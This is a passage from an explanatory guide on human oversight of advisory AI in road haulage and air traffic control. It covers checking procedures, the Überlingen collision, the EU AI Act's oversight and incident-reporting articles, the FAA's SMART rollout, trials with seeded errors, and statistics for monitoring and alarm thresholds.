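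Under this procedure, the dispatcher in the viaduct accident would have written "viaduct closed to high vehicles" in step 2, seen in step 3 that the route crossed it, and asked for the inland road.

Step 6 can handle far fewer trips than the planner. At ten minutes a trip, two dispatchers can plan 12 trips an hour by hand, or 84 a day, against the usual 400. If the planner fails in the morning, more than 300 trips won't leave that day. The haulier should decide beforehand which deliveries go first, so that priority doesn't go to the customers who complain most.

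The haulier could also prepare a book of standard routes for regular customers, with every bridge and tunnel already checked. The dispatcher would then only have to check closures, wind and driving hours, which might take three minutes. That would raise the daily total to 280 if every trip had a standard route. Someone would have to keep the book up to date, and it must be available when the computers are down.

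### When two sources disagree

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were on course to collide near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Moments later, the collision warning systems told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew kept following the controller and the Boeing's crew followed the warning system, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

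The warning system was conventional automation with fixed rules, not AI. Its advice was correct, and the collision happened because one crew followed it and the other didn't. The controller had no display of the advice given to the pilots. German investigators found that the rules for handling conflicts between the system's advice and a controller's instructions were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now require pilots to follow the system even if a controller tells them otherwise.

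The company has to decide the order of priority among sources in advance and teach it to everyone involved. People can't work out which source to trust in the last few seconds, and sensible individual choices aren't enough if they differ.

While a lorry is still in the yard, the haulier can follow whichever source is stricter. If the planner recommends a bridge but the operator's website shows it as closed, or the driver objects, the lorry waits. This will sometimes delay a trip because of an outdated notice, but that is a minor drawback. The rule doesn't establish that the diversion is safe, so the new route needs its own check.

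On the road, stopping can be dangerous too, and the stricter choice may not be obvious, so the haulier needs to rank the sources of instructions. Police instructions and road signs come first, then a call from the dispatcher, then the route on the screen. A driver who is still unsure stops at the next safe place and rings. The route planner must not automatically send a new route to a moving lorry, since the dispatcher might be giving the driver different directions at the same time.

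### What the AI Act and EASA expect

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider and the company that uses the system, which it calls the deployer. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. The provider builds in some of the safeguards and identifies others for the deployer to put in place. Overseers must be in a position to:

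- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly with systems that give recommendations;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system in a safe state.

Article 14 requires separate checks by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and even there it allows exceptions. A haulier therefore has to decide for itself whether a second dispatcher should check tanker routes.

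Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 26* page adds that deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report risks and incidents. They must also tell affected workers and their representatives that they are using the system.

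Neither article sets a minimum time for a decision or a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A company could train its dispatchers, give them a reject button, warn them about automation bias and still leave them 2.1 minutes for a six-minute check. That would hardly be "necessary support", but the Act doesn't explicitly rule it out. The provision on automation bias is also weak if a company treats a slide in a training course as enough, since even added accountability made no significant difference to the pilots in Mosier's study.

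The two articles may cover the haulier's shift software but probably not its route planner. They do not apply directly to aviation products under the amended Article 2(2), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The two articles are still a useful checklist for a purchase contract.

EASA goes further in explaining why a human "in the loop" is not enough. It expects the human to have a clear and workable role that includes training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery, and suggests that authorities ask whether the role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. The haulier's original arrangement is unrealistic in abnormal operations, because a storm brings more doubtful routes and leaves less time for each. Recovery is easy to forget when software only gives advice, but the lorries still need routes after the planner is switched off.

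### Oversight in air traffic control

Gaube and colleagues use air traffic control as one of four worked examples of their framework. Controllers use AI that predicts where aircraft will go, warns of conflicts and recommends ways to resolve them. They watch the alerts and compare them with other evidence, such as reports from ground staff. They also consider how reliable the system has been recently and how busy they are.

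A controller who receives a recommendation can accept it, override it, modify it or ask someone else, such as the pilot or a supervisor, to verify it. If the risk seems high, the controller can also temporarily disable the function that produced it and work manually, or escalate the problem to technical staff. The haulier's procedure includes all of these options except disabling a single function. That option would be worth adding, because a dispatcher who finds that the closure feed is wrong may still want the planner's travel times.

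The oversight in the example can also fail, because a controller and a supervisor may each think that the other is responsible, or heavy workload may leave the controller no time to check. Supervisors can deal with workload by splitting a busy piece of airspace or merging quiet ones. If the main systems become unusable, many air traffic services have a basic backup with just enough functions for all aircraft to land as soon as possible.

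The researchers describe this arrangement but don't test how well it works. They say oversight almost never becomes infeasible in air traffic control, but give no figures. The backup is still a good model because its aim is modest and definite. It only has to safely land the aircraft already in the air, not handle a normal day's traffic.

### Who takes over from a digital colleague?

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has developed DIRC, a digital air traffic controller that works alongside a human one. According to DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026), the two together handled up to 25% more traffic in simulations than the airspace sector's current maximum. DIRC can also carry out some tasks by itself, not just recommend actions. DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* describes the trials as exercises in which European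 controllers handled the traffic safely and efficiently, and reports that DIRC is meant to let one controller run a sector alone.

This could be very useful, because Europe is short of controllers. But a sector normally has two people, and the limit that DIRC helped to exceed takes account of both. IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, explains that a sector's declared capacity depends partly on the available staff and equipment. If DIRC fails, the safe limit falls at once, while the aircraft are still in the sector.

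Suppose the sector's limit is 40 aircraft an hour and each aircraft spends 12 minutes there. With DIRC, 50 aircraft an hour come through, so about 10 are in the sector at any time. Suppose also that one person alone can safely handle 32 an hour, or about six at a time. If DIRC fails and the neighbouring sectors immediately stop sending aircraft, the number takes a little over four minutes to fall to that level. If they need five minutes to stop the flow, the controller is overloaded for more than nine minutes. During that time the controller also has to find out what instructions DIRC has sent to the aircraft it was handling.

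DLR's two announcements report how much traffic the teams handled, but give no results for a sudden failure at the highest traffic level, which is the test a regulator should ask for. Hunger and Materne's study offers some evidence, although it had no digital controller. It compared 12 controllers working alone and in pairs, with extra support software and traffic above 80% of the sector's maximum. The controllers rated their workload about the same in both arrangements, but took significantly longer to answer questions about it when they were alone. When working alone, they may have had less spare attention than their ratings suggest, and they would need that attention to take over.

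Überlingen is a warning here too. The controller that night was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled the main phone lines and part of the conflict warning system. Controllers at another centre saw the danger but couldn't get through by phone.

People fail too, and if a lone controller fell ill, a digital system could keep the aircraft apart until help arrived. A second, independent digital system could also take over if the first failed. But until someone has demonstrated that these backups work, the air traffic service should accept only as much traffic as the remaining people and equipment can bring to safety after a failure, even if that uses up most of the 25%.

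An air traffic service can also use the software to reduce its controllers' workload instead of adding traffic. In *Human Machine Performance Envelope. Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant evaluation*, Bonelli (2026) reports that CODA reduced conflicts at peak times, with no measurable effect on the number of aircraft passing through. Bonelli expects it will probably allow more traffic later. The haulier might similarly be tempted to let one dispatcher go because the planner works so well. If the planner then failed, the remaining dispatcher could plan only six trips an hour.

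### What an overseer can fairly be blamed for

Gaube and colleagues warn that people who oversee AI recommendations can become scapegoats for failures that belong to designers or organisations. In air traffic control, the law may encourage this. The SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025), a report from a European research project, notes that liability currently falls on the controller who makes the decision. Nobody has yet defined how the tool's developer and the air traffic service would share liability if a digital assistant contributed to an accident.

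Faas and colleagues cite four conditions that a person must meet to be an effective overseer. They intended them as a guide to design, but they also work well as a test of fair blame. Here they are for the dispatcher who approved the viaduct:

| Condition | Meaning | The dispatcher on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Able to prevent the harm | Yes, by refusing the route |
| Epistemic access | Able to recognise the danger | Barely, since the screen showed an open road and no wind |
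| Self-control | In command of their own actions, and not exhausted, for example | Probably, though under pressure from a queue |
| Fitting intentions | Trying to do the job properly | Yes, as far as anyone knows |

The dispatcher could have refused but had almost no way of knowing that refusal was necessary. Most of the responsibility therefore lies with the haulier, which used the planner for high trailers without testing it on them, and perhaps with the provider, depending on what it had told the haulier.

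Once the haulier has a proper procedure, it can be fair to blame the dispatcher. A dispatcher who has six minutes to check a trip, reads that the viaduct is closed and approves the trip anyway to go home early deserves blame. So does one who types in a gust speed without looking it up. But if 20 doubtful trips arrive in an hour and the supervisor insists that all 57 lorries leave, the dispatcher can't do the checks, and the supervisor should answer for the result.

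Some managers will reasonably worry that dispatchers will become careless if they don't expect punishment. Deliberate shortcuts should not be excused, and European aviation law makes a similar distinction. Its "just culture" principle protects staff from punishment for honest mistakes that are consistent with their training and experience, but not for gross negligence or wilful violations. Staff who expect punishment for every mistake also stop reporting them, so the safety manager doesn't find out about hazards like the low bridge.

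Courts sometimes hold managers responsible as well as operators. After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court in 2007 convicted four employees of the air traffic control company involved, including three managers, of negligent homicide. Investigators had found that, for years, the company had tolerated one controller working alone at night.

To judge blame fairly, the haulier needs to know what the dispatcher could see and how much time they had to decide. For each approval, it should therefore save a copy of the screen, the age of each data feed, the length of the queue, the dispatcher's stated reason and a record of who set the staffing for that shift.

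## Trying out the system and its overseers before full use

The haulier now has a checking procedure on paper and a guess that its dispatchers miss 30% of hazardous routes. It can test both before the planner advises on all 400 trips a day. The trial has four stages: shadow running, simulator trials with the real staff, limited live use and wider use. The haulier writes down the pass marks for each stage before that stage begins, and moves on only if the planner and the dispatchers meet them.

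### The four stages

| Stage | What happens | Pass marks (assumed figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running, 60 days | The planner works on live data, and nobody acts on its routes | The planner proposes no closed road; its data feeds are current for 99% of trips; the rule check asks for at most 60 full checks on an ordinary day |
| Simulator trials, 20 days | One dispatcher at a time works through recorded days that contain wrong routes | The dispatchers catch at least 49 of 60 wrong routes and refuse at most 2% of good ones |
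| Limited live use, 60 days | The planner advises on 40 trips a day in calm weather | The dispatchers complete every step for 95% of trips; a supervisor finds no hazardous route among those they accepted |
| Wider use | The haulier adds one new condition at a time | The same marks apply again to each condition |

*Shadow running* means running a system on live data while nobody acts on its output. It shows whether the feeds arrive on time, how often the planner gives no route and how many trips the rule check flags. It is also the haulier's best chance to record how many hazardous routes dispatchers choose on their own, before the planner changes their habits, so they must not see the planner's routes during the shadow run.

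When the planner and a dispatcher choose different roads, a third person should judge both routes against bridge logs and weather records, without knowing which one the planner chose. If the haulier assumed that the dispatcher was right, every case where the planner chose a better road would count as an error.

Dispatchers still have to plan the 400 real trips from the book of standard routes. At three minutes each, this takes three dispatchers, so the haulier has to find one more for the trial. Sixty days would include only about 24 closures, so shadow running can't replace the separate closure tests. It also can't show how dispatchers respond to recommendations, because they don't receive any.

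A simulator can be used to test overseers before the system is in full use. For a dispatcher, it can be a spare desk with the real screen, a recorded day's data and a colleague who plays the drivers and customers on the phone. Some sessions should run at the pace of a storm day, and in at least one the planner should fail in the middle of the afternoon. The results will probably be a little better than normal performance, since people who know they are in a trial tend to look harder. The sessions also can't be used to predict how carefully the same people will check in their eighth month.

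In limited live use, lorries follow the planner's routes for the first time. The haulier might start with loaded high trailers in light wind and have a supervisor fully check each route after the dispatcher accepts it. This stage shows, for example, whether drivers understand the routes and whether dispatchers skip steps when customers ring.

A trial of 40 trips a day for 60 days covers 2,400 trips, too few to reveal much about accidents. The planner would give about one hazardous recommendation in that time. Even without a rule check, the rate in the event tree is only 1.5 dangerous trips per 100,000, so the chance of completing the trial without one is about 96%. The haulier should expect no dangerous trips whether or not its oversight works, so most of the criteria for passing this stage have to concern things that happen every day.

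The haulier then widens use by adding tankers, empty high trailers and winter weather one at a time. If it added all three together and refusals doubled, it would not know why. Each new condition should go through the simulator first. Monitoring has to continue after the trial because some problems will appear only after months of full use.

### Why the pass marks come first

A manager who has already paid for the planner can usually find something encouraging in the test results. Setting the pass marks beforehand makes this harder, but the haulier also has to decide in advance how large the test will be and how many attempts are allowed.

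Suppose dispatchers must catch at least 16 of 20 errors to pass the test, and their true catch rate is 70%. They have a 24% chance of passing on one attempt. If they can retake the test twice, with new errors each time, their chance of passing at least once is 56%. If they must catch at least 49 of 60 errors and have only one attempt, their chance of passing is about 3%.

The haulier should also decide what happens after a failure. A sensible rule is for the team to find the cause, make a change and repeat the stage with new cases. The person who decides whether the stage was passed shouldn't be the one who promised a launch date.

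### Choosing and hiding seeded errors

A *seeded error* is a deliberately wrong recommendation, inserted under safe conditions to measure how often overseers catch it. Airport security uses the same idea when it adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

The haulier can take the test errors from its own failure analysis, such as routes over closed viaducts, under low bridges or into strong wind. They should look like mistakes the planner could make, and the dispatcher must be able to find each one using the sources on the desk. In the simulator, the team switches off the rule that would have stopped the route, so that the trial tests the dispatcher rather than the rule check.

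At the planner's assumed rate of one hazardous route in 2,000, dispatchers would have to check 120,000 recommendations to see 60 errors. The haulier therefore has to make errors more common in the simulator than in real life, but not so common that everyone expects them. Spreading 60 errors over 20 simulator days of 200 trips each gives an error rate of 1.5%, which is still 30 times the assumed real rate. People find rare errors harder to spot, so the catch rate in real use is probably lower than the measured one. Some days should contain six errors and others none, so that a dispatcher who has found three doesn't stop looking.

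Seeding during live use needs more care:

- The error belongs to a dummy trip with no lorry or driver, and the software refuses to release it even if the dispatcher accepts it.
- The team changes only the recommended route. It never changes a bridge height or invents a closure, because a dispatcher might use that false information for a real trip.
- The screen reveals the error as soon as the dispatcher has decided.
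- Seeding stops in storms, when the dispatchers need all their time for real hazards.
- The logs label every dummy trip, so that nobody trains the travel-time model on it.

The haulier should tell the dispatchers that it seeds errors, but not when or of what kind. Secret tests would damage trust once discovered. The safety manager should use each error only once, because the two dispatchers will talk to each other, and should avoid patterns such as always choosing the same customer. If most of the errors are low bridges, the dispatchers will get better at spotting them but may pay less attention to wind. Managers shouldn't use the scores for bonuses or punishment, because the safest way to get a good score is to refuse every doubtful recommendation.

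### What 42 out of 60 means

Suppose the dispatchers catch 42 of the 60 seeded errors. The catch rate *p* is 70%, but another 60 errors might have given a different figure. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where *n* is the number of errors and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 60, this gives 0.688 ± 0.113, or about 57% to 80%, so the miss rate is about 20% to 43%. In the event tree with the shared map error, that means 0.24 to 0.51 dangerous trips a year, a much narrower range than the 0.12 to 1.08 the haulier had before the trial.

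The dispatchers nevertheless failed. The haulier set the pass mark at 49 because that is the lowest score that puts the whole interval above 70%. Testing with more errors would narrow the interval, but slowly. For example, 168 catches out of 240 would give an interval of 64% to 75%.

The total can also hide which errors the dispatchers miss. They might have caught 19 of 20 wind errors, 17 of 20 closures and only 6 of 20 low bridges. More training on wind would then be a waste of time. The haulier would do better to stop relying on dispatchers to catch low bridges and improve the rule check for them instead.

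The formula treats the 60 answers as independent, which is doubtful when they come from two people. One dispatcher might have caught 28 of 30 and the other 14 of 30. The haulier can accept a trial with only two people, since they are the ones who will do the job, but it has to look at their results separately and test any new dispatcher.

### Good routes that dispatchers refuse

A dispatcher who refused every route would catch all 60 errors. The trial therefore has to count refusals among the 3,940 good routes too.

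Suppose the dispatchers refuse 10% of the good routes, or about 10,000 trips a year. Planning the replacements by hand at ten minutes each would take 1,667 hours, or nearly seven hours every working day, which is almost all of one dispatcher's time. The refusals could also make the trips more dangerous, because some of the replacement routes would be hazardous.

The haulier can compare two dispatchers using *d′* ("d-prime"), a measure from psychology. It converts the catch rate and the rate of false refusals into positions on a normal curve and subtracts the second from the first. A dispatcher who catches 70% of errors and refuses 2% of good routes scores 0.52 − (−2.05) = 2.57. One who catches 90% and refuses 20% scores 1.28 − (−0.84) = 2.12. The second dispatcher catches more errors mostly by refusing more routes, and is worse at telling good routes from bad ones. The haulier might still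 prefer the second dispatcher for petrol tankers, where a missed error is far worse than a delay.

### With and without the planner

To find out whether the planner makes trips safer, the haulier has to compare dispatchers who use it with dispatchers who don't, because even a good catch rate doesn't prove that it does. The haulier can test this on 200 difficult trips from past storms and closures. One dispatcher plans the first 100 with the planner and the other 100 by hand, and a second dispatcher does the reverse. Both get as much time as they would have at work.

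The planner alone might choose 40 hazardous routes, the dispatchers working by hand 12, and the dispatchers using the planner 18. The dispatchers would have caught more than half of the planner's errors, but the haulier would still have been safer without it on these trips. If a year includes 200 such trips, the planner would have to prevent at least six hazardous routes on ordinary days to offset the six it adds on these.

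### The FAA's SMART system

The FAA is trying out a much larger advisory system, under close scrutiny from Congress. SMART, short for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories, predicts where flights will exceed the capacity of an airport or a piece of airspace, and suggests other routes or departure times. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes it as a planning layer that works alongside existing systems.

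Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, reports that specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review data from 200 streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing. They send scheduling recommendations to the FAA's Command Center in Virginia, which passes them to the facilities in charge of the affected airspace. Managers there decide whether to act on them. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the FAA is also testing SMART with airlines to help them find better routes for the flight plans they submit.

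#### From three airports to the whole country

In mid-June 2026 an FAA adviser described a "bounded introduction" of SMART, limited to traffic at 24,000 feet and above, according to CAPA's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026). On 22 June the FAA announced that it had chosen Air Space Intelligence, which already made software for Alaska Airlines dispatchers, to supply SMART and a new traffic flow system. Limited use began on 21 September with flights at the three main airports around Washington. The FAA planned a 90-day validation period.

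On 9 October, more than two dozen Democrats in Congress asked for a pause. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (2026), they asked whether the FAA had completed a formal safety assessment and how SMART performs in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage. They also asked what training staff had received, how the FAA records overrides, and which metrics would be used to judge whether the 90 days were a success. On 13 October, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate.

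The FAA expanded SMART to all 22 en route centres, which manage traffic between airports, on 10 November, 50 days into the 90-day period. Two weeks later, 24 House Democrats criticised the expansion of what they called a "largely untested system" and asked for the validation data by 30 November, according to CNA. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would reply to the lawmakers.

SMART did not cause the nationwide ground stop of 13 November, which came three days after the expansion. The FAA ruled it out because SMART doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system, AVweb reports. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford blamed a telecommunications failure that began when a contractor's technician forced through a router installation in Arkansas, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). The contractor,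 L3Harris, attributes the failure to an incompatibility between two types of router. On 2 December Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked for an inspector general's investigation into the contractor and the FAA's oversight of it, not into SMART, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*.

#### The FAA's case

Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that SMART is separate from the systems in towers and en route centres, and that controllers keep authority over separating aircraft. This is a strong argument because controllers can still see the aircraft on their own displays and keep them apart if SMART recommends a bad route. The usual result of a bad recommendation should therefore be a delay. People also review each recommendation at several points, often long before departure.

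The FAA reports that SMART helped reroute 180 flights in the Washington area, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. Bedford described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed and forced 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. He thinks SMART's predictions could have helped planners route flights around it. The FAA could test this by replaying that day through SMART, using only the data it would have had at each minute.

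Bedford said the expansion was made because airlines and others in the industry wanted to test SMART on routes elsewhere. That is reasonable up to a point, because using SMART around Washington in autumn can't show how it handles a blizzard in Chicago. Davis's *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* reports that officials also said phased testing, staff training and assessments came before the expansion. ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool* reports that airline chiefs have publicly supported the project and that United's Scott Kirby expects it could greatly reduce delays in bad weather.

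#### The critics' case

Critics mainly object that the FAA has published no benchmarks. At the hearing, Representative Hank Johnson asked Bedford which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand. Bedford replied that the FAA had embedded a safety officer in the project and that SMART was separate from the controllers' systems, but he named no specific benchmark. Without one, nobody outside the agency can tell whether SMART performed well enough in its first 50 days.

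The other complaint concerns the staff. According to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), the controllers' union said at the launch that it had taken no part in SMART's design, testing or implementation and so couldn't judge its effect on controllers. The October letter cites several sources who said that front-line safety staff heard about the launch only days beforehand or not at all. According to MeriTalk, the audit request adds that these staff had little or no input and limited training, and it questions the choice of such congested airspace for the first trial. The November letter mentions reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised concerns.

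The lawmakers also cite a memorandum from the White House budget office that classes AI in traffic control systems as "high-impact" and requires agencies to test it, assess its effects and train its operators before use. In their October letter, they asked whether the Department of Transportation had classed SMART as high-impact. The memorandum covers federal agencies' own use of AI, so it wouldn't apply to a private haulier.

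#### What the evidence supports

Because SMART is separate from controllers' systems, it is unlikely to cause a collision, but it could still give controllers too much work. Suppose SMART predicts that a gap between two storms will stay open, and planners send 20 extra flights towards it. If the gap closes, controllers have to turn all of them at once in crowded airspace. The FAA could measure this risk by counting how often traffic exceeds a sector's limit after managers accept a recommendation, and comparing that with similar days without SMART.

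The human reviews also need testing, because the Command Center and the local manager may rely on the SMART centre's review, just as a second dispatcher may rely on the first. With the miss rates assumed for the dispatchers, 2.7% of bad recommendations would get past three independent reviewers, but 19% would get past them if the second and third trusted the first. Having staff from all three places review recommendations with planted errors in a simulator would show which figure is closer to the actual rate.

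The savings are encouraging but don't show that the system is safe. Even if none of the 180 reroutes caused a problem, that would only suggest a failure rate below about one in 60 for flights in similar conditions.

None of this shows that SMART is dangerous. The FAA's case was good enough for a limited trial, but weaker for expanding from one region to all 22 centres in a single step. The agency could have added two or three centres with different weather and published the results before adding the rest. It can still publish its benchmarks, the number of recommendations that managers refused, and their reasons before the original 90 days end on 20 December.

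## Monitoring the system in service and deciding when to stop it

Suppose the planner and the dispatchers have passed every stage of the trial, and the planner now advises on all 400 trips a day. The trial results will go out of date as roads, vehicles, software and people's habits change. EASA suggests that regulators ask how a company will detect and manage falling performance, changing data, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment. The haulier can answer only if it keeps good records and has decided beforehand who may switch the planner off.

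### What to record for each recommendation

| Item | Example for one trip | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Empty trailer, 4.72 m high; gusts of 46 km/h; closure list 6 minutes old | Whether the trip was within the validated conditions |
| Versions | Model 8.3, map of 2 March, rule set 14 | Whether a fault began with an update |
| Advice | Viaduct, 70 minutes, no warning | What the dispatcher had to judge |
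| Decision | Refused after 5 minutes 40 seconds | Whether there was time for a full check |
| Reason | "Gusts near the limit and rising" | Whether refusals are about safety or convenience |
| Outcome | Arrived by the inland road; viaduct closed 20 minutes after departure | Whether the advice was hazardous |

The outcome is the hardest item to record, because a lorry can arrive safely by a dangerous route. Each night, the haulier should therefore run a program that compares the day's recommended routes, including the refused ones, with the final bridge logs and weather records. This review can find hazardous recommendations that nobody questioned at the time.

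CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard on logging from May 2026, counts an expected change that doesn't happen as an event. The log should therefore record the closure lists that arrived and also note that the two o'clock list did not. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the draft requires the provider to keep logs long enough for people to identify the harm and trace it to its source. The AI Act's minimum of six months may be too short for that, since a court case after a fatal crash can take years. Storage is cheap, since a year's records take up 25 gigabytes at 250 kilobytes a trip, including an image of the screen.

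The same records show how fast each dispatcher works and where each driver goes. *New Technology*, a statement by the international federation of transport unions (ITF), warns that systems like these can create constant surveillance. The haulier can limit this by letting only the safety manager see records with names.

### What a 99% acceptance rate means

A high acceptance rate is normal when the planner is good, but it does not show whether dispatchers are catching the hazardous routes. About 50 of the year's 100,000 recommendations are hazardous, so dispatchers who refused only those would accept 99.95%. Dispatchers who approved all 50 and refused 1,000 other routes because customers disliked the arrival times would still accept 99%.

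It helps to split the figure by risk. The rule check flags about 10,000 trips a year, and most of the hazardous ones are among them. Two pairs of dispatchers with the same overall rate could look like this:

| | Attentive dispatchers | Inattentive dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals among 10,000 flagged trips | 550 (5.5%) | 100 (1%) |
| Refusals among 90,000 other trips | 450 (0.5%) | 900 (1%) |
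| Overall acceptance rate | 99% | 99% |

The inattentive pair refuse flagged trips no more often than ordinary ones, which suggests they aren't looking at what the rules flagged. Decision times can also help reveal inattention. If a third of the checks that should take six minutes are done in under one, the dispatchers are skipping steps, but a long time may only mean that someone stepped away.

The most direct measure is the share of hazardous recommendations that dispatchers refuse, counting both seeded errors and cases found in the hindsight review. As in the trial, managers shouldn't turn these measures into targets.

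### Choosing what to count

Dangerous trips are too rare to give an early warning. The FAA's safety management manual advises against using the worst credible outcome as a target and recommends counting less severe events, such as unauthorised vehicle movements on taxiways. The haulier can count hazardous recommendations, whether or not a driver followed them.

For each hazard, the FAA wants a plan that states what staff will monitor, how often and for how long, and how they will detect side effects on neighbouring systems. If nobody collects the necessary data yet, collecting it becomes a safety requirement. A new procedure may need monitoring only for a short period while people get used to it, but new rules on the distance between aircraft may need several years of monitoring.

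The haulier's plan for closed bridges might require the safety manager to count hazardous recommendations every Friday for as long as the planner is in use, and to check whether diverted lorries are crowding the inland road.

### An alarm threshold

The haulier expects 50 hazardous recommendations in a 50-week year, or one a week. Some weeks will have more by chance. If the recommendations are independent of each other, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly *k* in a week when the average is *λ*:

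P(*k*) = e^(−*λ*) × *λ*^*k* / *k*!

With *λ* = 1, the probabilities of zero, one, two and three are 36.8%, 36.8%, 18.4% and 6.1%, which leaves 1.9% for four or more. An alarm set at four would therefore go off falsely about once a year, and one set at three would do so four times a year. An alarm set at five would go off falsely only about once in five years, but it would take longer to detect a real fault.

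If a fault raises the average to four a week, the alarm set at four has a 57% chance of going off in any week, so the haulier would notice the fault in just under two weeks on average.

All of this assumes that the haulier finds every hazardous recommendation. Suppose it finds only 40%:

| | Finds all of them | Finds 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal weekly count | 1 | 0.4 |
| False alarms at a threshold of four | About one a year | About one in 26 years |
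| Chance of an alarm each week after the true rate rises to four | 57% | 8% |
| Average wait for the alarm | 1.8 weeks | 13 weeks |

The lack of false alarms would be reassuring, but the alarm would have only an 8% chance of detecting the fault each week. Lowering the threshold to two raises that chance to 48% but causes about three false alarms a year. The haulier therefore has to estimate what share of errors it finds before it sets the threshold. Seeded errors and the hindsight review can both help it make that estimate.

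If people stop noticing hazardous recommendations, the number reported falls and the planner seems to have improved, so the haulier should also investigate when the number is suspiciously low. Five weeks in a row without a reported hazardous recommendation would happen by chance only about once in five years. After such a run, the safety manager should plant some errors in the recommendations to find out whether anyone is still checking them.

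A weekly count is also a poor way to detect a slow decline. Over ten weeks, the haulier expects ten hazardous recommendations and has a 2.7% chance of 17 or more. If the true rate has doubled, that chance is 78%. The weekly alarm is about as likely to detect a doubling in that time, but it gives seven times as many false alarms as an alarm set at 17 over ten weeks.

Hazardous recommendations aren't independent, since one storm can produce four in an afternoon. An alarm in a stormy week is therefore weaker evidence of a new fault, but the haulier should still investigate it.

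### Drift

*Drift* is gradual change that makes old test results a poor guide to present performance. It can affect the data, for example when a new bypass changes traffic or a supplier starts collecting speeds from different phones. It can also affect the work, for example when dispatchers start approving routes earlier in the day or the haulier wins a customer whose loads are unusually high. The planner itself can cause drift. If it rarely recommends the inland road, few lorries go that way, so the travel-time model has little recent data about it.

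One common measure of change, the population stability index, comes from credit scoring. It compares each category's share of trips during testing, *e*, with its share now, *a*, and adds up (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*) over the categories. Suppose tankers made 60% of trips during testing and now make 40%, with high trailers making the rest in both periods. The index is 0.16. By convention, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change.

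The index can miss changes that matter for safety. If the share of trips with empty high trailers, which wind can overturn, triples from 1% to 3%, the index is only 0.02. The haulier should therefore count its most dangerous kinds of trip separately, and track the planner's travel-time errors separately for storms and closures.

### Which changes need new tests

Sudden changes are easier to manage if someone is told about them. Many providers update their software over the internet, so the haulier's contract should require advance notice, a version number and a way to return to the previous version.

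| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New travel-time model | Closure tests with new cases, replays of past storms, and a week of shadow running beside the old version |
| New map or data supplier | Comparison of a sample of bridge heights with surveys; tests with late and missing data; a check that the rule check doesn't use the same source |
| New vehicle type, cargo or region | Safety screening, failure analysis, simulator trial and limited live use |
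| New screen layout or explanation | Simulator trial with seeded errors |
| New dispatcher | Simulator trial for that person |
| Fewer dispatchers or longer shifts | Time budget, simulator trial at the new pace, and a test of the fallback |

Companies easily overlook staffing because it isn't a software change, but cutting a shift can weaken oversight more than a new model does.

Removing a safeguard is also a change. The FAA requires a new risk analysis if anyone alters or removes a safety requirement after a change is part of normal operations. When the provider connects a feed of wind warnings, for example, a manager will probably want to drop the hourly check of the bridge operators' websites. The haulier should first test what happens when the feed fails, because the websites may be the only independent source left.

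Small updates can add up to a very different planner, so once a year the haulier should compare the current version with the one that passed the trial, not just with last month's.

### Reporting incidents and near misses

A driver who turns back just before a low bridge has discovered a hazardous recommendation and lost only time. The haulier learns of it only if the driver reports it. The FAA's manual warns that a record with no incidents doesn't mean the future risk is zero, because people may not have reported incidents that happened. A report should take two minutes by phone, and the safety manager can get the other details from the log.

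Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national authority. A serious incident is one that has led to harm, such as death, serious injury or serious damage to property, so near misses don't count. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

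The provider must then investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect later analysis of the causes. If the software updates itself, an overnight repair could erase the evidence. Switching the system off doesn't alter it, so the haulier can stop using it at once and ask the provider to preserve a copy.

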